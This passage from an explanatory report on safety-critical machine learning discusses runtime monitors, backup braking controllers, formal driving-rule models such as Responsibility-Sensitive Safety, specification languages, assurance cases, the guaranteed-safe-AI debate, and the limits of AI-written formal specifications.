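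### Monitoring conditions and inputs

Testing misses some failures, so engineers also add runtime monitors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors for operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs and likely model errors.

A monitor for operating conditions can ensure that a system runs only inside its operational design domain, provided that sensors can measure the conditions that define it. Uber's system, for example, would start only on roads that the company had mapped, but Uber left the operator to judge whether the weather was suitable.

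A monitor for unfamiliar inputs compares each new input with the training data. One method records the lowest and highest output of each neuron during training. If a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 4 and a new image produces 7, the monitor flags the image. If the monitor doesn't flag an image, we know only that the image resembles the training data by this measure.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives three examples for a European sign classifier. A Chinese sign would be outside its domain. A rare European sign would be inside the domain but might have too few training examples. The model might also have failed to learn a sign that was covered in the training data, and a comparison with that data could easily miss this failure.

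Earlier research cited by Dario and colleagues found that unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to error, because models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. A monitor that flagged every Chinese sign would have a detection rate of 100% on that test, but might not flag the muddy 30 sign that the classifier reads as "50". To assess a monitor's value for safety, testers need to measure what share of the model's errors the monitor catches under realistic conditions. Most detectors of unfamiliar inputs are designed for models that classify whole images, and few are designed for models that locate objects within them, which cars and aircraft also need.

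Monitors for likely errors address this more directly. Dario and colleagues describe one that checks for labels that keep changing and objects that suddenly disappear. It might have flagged the changing labels in Tempe, although the car would still have needed a safe way to respond.

The rate of false alarms matters as much as the detection rate. If a camera takes 30 images a second and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, it will raise a false alarm about every three seconds. Engineers can require ten flagged images in a row before raising an alarm, but this takes a third of a second, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels about 7 metres. Uber's car travelled about 19 metres during its one-second delay.

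### Limits on outputs

Engineers can also place a small program between the model and the controls to block any output that breaks a stated rule. For example, it could block any command to move a car while a school bus's stop arm is out. The program is simple enough to verify fully, so engineers can prove that no blocked command reaches the controls, whatever the model outputs.

The proof depends on correct information about a school bus's stop arm, which in practice comes from another trained model. Rules can also conflict, as they did when Waymo's cars passed school buses, so each new rule needs testing alongside the existing ones.

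### A simple backup controller

When a monitor finds a problem, a simpler controller can take over. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup might only apply the brakes. It must take over while

distance to the obstacle > v × t + v² / (2b),

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and b is the deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 39 metres. Engineers can prove that the car will stop in time without analysing the main network. But the proof assumes that the car knows where the obstacle is and that the road gives enough grip.

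The Uber car had a backup of this kind, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but the braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. NTSB reports that Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors and a constant walking pace, so the system might have avoided her less often in reality. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available while Uber's system was driving.

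Braking is not always safe, since a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the Boeing demonstration used a second planner. A sepsis model has no equivalent fallback, and if it fails, patients depend on doctors and nurses noticing their symptoms.

### The limits of incident evidence

These cases are well documented because someone died, a regulator investigated or researchers had access to the data, so they are not a representative sample. School buses in Austin have cameras that photograph passing vehicles, and the same behaviour might go unrecorded in a city without such cameras. Lee and colleagues could not count software corrections that manufacturers did not label as recalls.

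Incident reports also cannot show how many failures verification or monitoring has prevented, or whether a system is safer than the alternative. Five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if this is true, its cars could still be worse than people at obeying a particular rule.

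The table's judgements about what could have checked each requirement were also made with hindsight. A test for a conflict between two driving rules is easy to design once a car has passed a school bus, but if a system had 200 such rules, engineers would have had to consider 19,900 pairs beforehand.

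## Attempts to write down more of what stakeholders mean

Uber's engineers had no requirement about pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so they had no such requirement to test. Researchers have tried several ways of writing down more of what people expect, including measuring human eyesight and turning driving rules into formulas.

### Requirements taken from human vision

In a local robustness property, an engineer chooses how far each pixel may change. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the limit on human eyesight instead. Its principle is that if a change doesn't affect what people see in an image, it shouldn't affect the model's answer either.

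About 2,000 online participants looked at photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they contained a car. Some photographs were originals, and the rest had one of eight alterations, such as frost, blur or a change in contrast. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

Hu and colleagues measured each visible loss of quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

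visual change = 1 − VIF.

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure that predicts how good an altered image looks to people compared with the original. The estimated point at which participants' accuracy dropped significantly was 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random changes in colour.

Up to that point, a model must be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. A second requirement, with its own limits, is consistency, which means the model must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the alteration is barely visible. Engineers can check consistency without labels.

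A requirement of this kind could expose the error on the muddy 30 sign. If engineers add artificial mud to a clean photograph and people still read "30", a classifier's switch to "50" counts as a mistake.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. ResNet50 failed even though it was right on 99.5% of the originals and 99.1% of the images with added noise. To pass, its accuracy on the noisy images had to exceed its accuracy on the originals by more than the sampling error, about 1 percentage point, so even a perfect score might not have been enough. Some drops in accuracy were much larger, such as one model's fall from 99.4% to 91.3% on small, low-resolution images when the contrast changed. A follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), found that no model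 fully matched people across the whole range of alterations, although a few did slightly better than people at particular levels.

The limits apply to one task and one kind of image. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on the low-resolution ones, so a carmaker would need a new experiment for road signs. Drivers also usually look at a sign for longer than 200 milliseconds. Engineers still need a separate test of accuracy, because both requirements compare a model with itself and a model that answered "no car" to every image would satisfy them.

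### Driving rules as formulas

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, started from the law. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and wanted a precise version of the duty to take reasonable care, much like the UK's "careful and competent" driver. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, formalises five rules:

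- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take the right of way when others fail to give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the model defines a safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max).

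Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first three terms add up to the rear car's longest possible stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's shortest. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

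Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, and the rear car may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. It brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the front car at 8. Then

d = 20 + 1.5 + 23²/8 − 20²/16 = 62.6 metres.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 62.6 m |
| The rear car responds in half a second | 43.2 m |
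| The rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared | 40.6 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 87.6 m |

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is short. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes. Since d allows for the hardest braking the front car is assumed to do, the rear car either stops in time or the gap becomes safe again. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, so it covers the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof of this part of the model.

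If regulators assume that cars brake gently, the proof no longer applies when a real car brakes harder. If they assume extremely hard braking, self-driving cars will leave such long gaps that they hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates the model in a logic of obligations and permissions, calls the difference between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social", because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

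The proof also assumes that the car measures the gap and the speeds accurately. Suppose its cameras overestimate the gap by 10 metres, giving 62.6 metres when the true gap is 52.6. If the front car then brakes as hard as the formula allows, the rear car could follow the rule and still hit it at about 9 metres per second, or 20 mph.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately. They propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a rate of one death per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a system that makes no dangerous error in 100,000 hours probably makes fewer than one every 33,000 hours. Two independent systems with that error rate would both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, which may be why 100,000 hours would be enough. But fog or low sun could affect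 both systems at once, and the calculation would then greatly underestimate how often both fail.

The five rules also leave out much of what people expect from a driver. For example, none of them requires a car to stay stopped behind a school bus with its stop arm out.

### Properties in human concepts

Engineers could avoid pixel ranges if they could write properties in words. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a language for this. One of their properties is that if a classifier labels an image "truck", the image should show wheels more strongly than ears:

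predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

Mangal and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to give "wheels" a mathematical meaning. CLIP represents both pictures and captions as lists of numbers, so captions that mention wheels define a direction, and a picture scores high for wheels if its list points in a similar direction. They then fitted a linear formula that translates the classifier's internal description of an image into CLIP's. A solver can search a range of internal descriptions for one that the classifier labels "truck" even though ears score higher than wheels. Each search takes seconds because it involves only the classifier's last layer.

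For road signs, an engineer might require that an image labelled "50" resemble a five more than a three. But the scores for these concepts are computed from the classifier's own internal description of the image, which may be wrong. In one test, a classifier labelled a plane as a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when given the image, but answered "ship" when given the translated version of the classifier's description. A classifier that misreads the muddy 30 sign might likewise describe it internally as a five and satisfy the property. The proof can show that the classifier's answer matches its description of the image, but both may be wrong.

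Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only for the concepts as CLIP represents them. They checked these representations statistically on labelled photographs, so the formal proof depends on a statistical test of another trained model.

### More expressive specification languages

Even a good property is of little use if experts can't read it. A network usually receives rescaled numbers, so a road engineer who thinks in metres may not recognise the property that a verifier checks. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a language in which people write the property once, in ordinary units. The tool then translates the property into the forms needed to train the network, verify it, and reason about the rest of the system in a theorem prover.

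Their example is a car that a network keeps on a road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. They prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the position sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. The proof needs the network to satisfy

−1.25 < c + 2x − y < 1.25

whenever both x and y are between −3.25 and 3.25. Here x is the car's current measured position relative to the centre of the road, y is the previous measurement, and c is the network's change to the car's sideways speed. If the car has drifted from 0.5 to 1 metre off centre, c must be between −2.75 and −0.25, which steers it back.

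This proof covers the whole system, which is much closer to what a passenger wants than a proof about the network alone. It still assumes that the sensor is accurate, which would be hard to prove if the position came from a camera and a second network. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Vehicle also works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, a rival platform.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the common file format for verifiers a precise mathematical meaning, which its designers checked with a theorem prover. The first version had no formal definition, so different tools accepted incompatible variants of it. Engineers can now state that two networks have the same structure but different weights, which makes it easier to compare a model before and after retraining. They must also choose between the number format the network uses and exact real numbers. If they choose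 real numbers, they explicitly accept that rounding could make a proof invalid for the deployed network.

These languages reduce the risk that a tool checks something other than what the engineer meant, but they do not define what counts as a legible 30 sign.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case can include requirements that engineers cannot write as formulas. They begin with a broad claim, such as that a car obeys speed limits on British roads, and divide it into smaller claims that they can support with evidence. For the sign classifier, they might use a random sample of photographs to show accuracy, a proof to show stability, and trials to show that drivers can take over in time. Reviewers then judge whether the smaller claims together justify the broad one.

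The weakest point of a safety case is often a claim that nobody thought to include. People who write a case for their own product may also look mainly for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

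Combining different kinds of evidence is also difficult. If a case needs five independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. In practice the claims are rarely independent, and nobody has a reliable way to assign a probability to a claim such as "we have identified all the hazards".

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues think formal methods can go much further. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable effects, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a small example whose world model consists of assumptions about how cars accelerate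 and brake.

Andrew Dickson replied in 2024 that the physical world and harm to people are too complicated to model this way. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, engineers could not measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) favours using formal verification alongside other methods, but thinks that many papers substantially overclaim.

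Advocates answer that the world model need not be complete. Where engineers are unsure, they can make the model allow for more than could really happen, as the safe-distance formula can assume very hard braking. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, adds that the approach doesn't guarantee a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

Using a probability avoids the need for certainty, but it does not answer Dickson's main objection, because the probability is also calculated from the world model. If the model leaves out flooded roads, a calculated rate of one crash per billion hours does not account for them. Cautious assumptions help only when engineers know what to be cautious about and the result is still useful. A car that left an 87.6-metre gap might be tolerable. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic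 asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Another participant thought much of the plan was undeveloped but saw real promise in using AI to make software more secure.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, partly because even simple forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and tools now do it routinely for small ones. Stating the right property would still be difficult even with unlimited computation.

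Recent experiments support the advocates for narrow systems. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) studies emergency braking based on camera images, and trains a network to generate the image a camera would produce in each situation. With black-and-white images, the method settled every part of the problem, including 38% that the best earlier verifier had left open. With colour images, it settled over 80%. But the image generator learned only from simulated images, so the results may not apply to a real camera.

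*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this weakness by combining a guarantee about the model with a statistical check that the model fits the place where the system will operate. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, Yu warns that a system with good predictions can still be unsafe because of errors elsewhere, for example in planning or in carrying out an action.

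The dispute is therefore largely about which systems Dickson's objection applies to. The objection is strong for a general assistant, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers, but weak for a braking system that a few physical quantities can describe.

### Cheap proofs and AI-written specifications

AI systems can now produce difficult proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists a 91,000-line verified library on the gaps between prime numbers, and a new result that an AI system found by itself on a longstanding problem about the zeta function. People don't have to trust the AI, because a small checking program rejects any faulty proof. This could make proofs like those for the car in the crosswind much less laborious. But *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

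*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a program that sorts a list. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In the paper's collection of specifications for short textbook programs, all 182 faulty examples passed formal verification.

AI can write both specifications and proofs, but *AI for software engineering* warned in 2025 that it can also hallucinate specifications. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a C program that did not meet it, without telling them the program was wrong. A good specification should make verification of that program fail. Each model produced a specification classified as faithful for only about a quarter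 of the 903 incorrect programs.

The best of the three, GPT-5.5, wrote 33 specifications that an incorrect program passed. In 27 of these, it had apparently copied the program's error. The researchers could not classify another 303 of its specifications, some of which may have been right. They had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and newer models would probably do better. The copied errors are still a warning for machine learning, where developers often have no detailed description of the behaviour other than the trained model itself.

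Amster and colleagues' tool looks for mismatches between a specification and the original request. One language model translates the specification back into plain English without seeing the request, and another compares the two texts. The tool's score, which averages how often it accepted good specifications and how often it caught bad ones, was between 88% and 93% across four formal languages. A single model that saw both texts scored between 80% and 84%. The tool is accurate enough to help find mistakes but not to replace a person's review.

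*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right. For example, someone who asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. The TiCoder system finds inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is correct. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

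A similar method might work for road signs, but it would help much less with predicting which patients will relapse, since doctors don't know that either.
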